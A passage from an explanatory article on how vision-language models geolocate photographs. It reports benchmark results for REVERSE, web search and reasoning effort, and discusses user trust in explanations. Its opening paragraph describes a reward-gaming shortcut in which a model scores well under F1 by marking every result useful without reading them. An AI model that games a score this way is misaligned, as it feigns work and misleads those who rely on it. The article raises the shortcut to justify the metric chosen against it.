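During training, Li and colleagues compared the REVERSE model's lists of useful results with labels from a larger model. They scored the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives 0 to any model that marks every result as useful. A simpler measure, the F1 score, would have encouraged the model to trust everything. If three of ten results are useful, a model that marks all ten gets an F1 score of 0.46 without reading them. On the same ten results, a model that picks two useful ones and one useless one gets a Matthews coefficient of 0.52. This solves a problem much like the one Kalai and colleagues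 describe, because the model no longer earns a reward for indiscriminate answers.

REVERSE placed 48.3% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within 25 km, compared with 37.2% for an untuned Qwen3-VL model twice its size. Search can't account for the whole gain, because REVERSE was first trained on 4 million geotagged photographs without tools. On YFCC4K, which has more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks, it reached 27.5%, compared with 12.4% for the untuned model of the same size and 35.9% for G3, a method that compares pictures with a geotagged collection. The researchers found that tools give "little leverage" when a scene has no distinctive visual clues.

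The evidence for both systems is therefore about errors. Search's effect on confidence is less clear, and it could make matters worse for the user. In the Tow Center's test, Deep Research and similar settings made chatbots more likely to answer but not clearly more accurate.

### Longer reasoning

*Where on Earth?* (2025) separated photographs with few clues from those with many. For 500 panoramas, the model chooses among four countries, usually neighbours. The researchers had removed easy pictures, such as those with national flags or distinctive lettering. For another 310 pictures, which generally contain more detail, the model has to give a location as precise as a street.

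| Change | Few clues (country) | More clues (street level) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding web search | Average drop of 1.72%, and 13.2% for GPT-4o | Average relative gain of 6.5% |
| More reasoning, from low to medium | | Relative gain of 14.0% on pictures from Bilibili, 5.9% on those from YouTube |
| More reasoning, from medium to high | Gain of 1.3% for o3, drop of 2.51% for GPT-5 without search | No gain |

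With 500 questions, changes of one or two points could easily be chance, so for most models the country results show no benefit but no clear harm either. GPT-4o's loss is too large to dismiss as chance. In one example, it answered correctly without web search but overlooked the trees and the style of the fencing when it had search. In another failure, GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model, identified the right territory from the coastline but rejected it after further reasoning.

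The researchers also recorded which clues people considered important and checked whether each model used them. Models that used more of these clues on a picture tended to answer better, but the correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.39. Models often read several clues correctly but missed the decisive one.

Newer results are similar. In 2026, Zhang and Wang found that a checklist of visual clues made no clear difference. In SIGNPOST-BENCH, Li and colleagues asked two models to write out the visual and textual evidence before locating pictures with false signs. Compared with a prompt that asked only for coordinates, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 36.9 to 38.3 but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 20.4 to 15.1. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may make better use of extra reasoning.

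Moderate reasoning therefore reduces errors when a picture contains enough to reason about. These experiments scored accuracy, so they can't show whether moderate reasoning also lowers a model's confidence in its errors. If the chatbot shows its working, readers may become more confident in those errors, because people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more.
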